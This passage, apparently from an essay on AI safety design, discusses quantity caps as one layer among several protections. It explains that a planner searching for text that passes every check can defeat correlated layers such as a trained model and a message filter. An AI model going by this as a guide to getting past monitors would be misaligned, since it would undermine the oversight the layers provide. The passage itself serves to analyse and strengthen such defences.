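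Such a cap is most valuable alongside other protections. If three layers each let through one harmful action in ten and fail independently, together they let through one in a thousand. But failures are rarely independent when a planner searches for whatever passes every check. A language model trained to behave well and a filter that reads its messages might both misjudge the same cleverly worded text. Wording doesn't affect a meter that counts forms, because the meter doesn't interpret the text. Anthropic already combines several layers, including training and automatic classifiers, on the grounds that users give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. In Philadelphia, the spam label in the police site's own records was the protection that worked.

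A loose cap can do harm if people use it as a reason to skip other checks, such as the more rigorous failure analyses that Boeing didn't do for MCAS.

Loose caps work against harms that grow with the capped quantity, such as the theft of model weights, mass messaging and heavy blows from a robot arm. They do little to prevent a harm that needs only one small act, such as making a spark beside open solvent.
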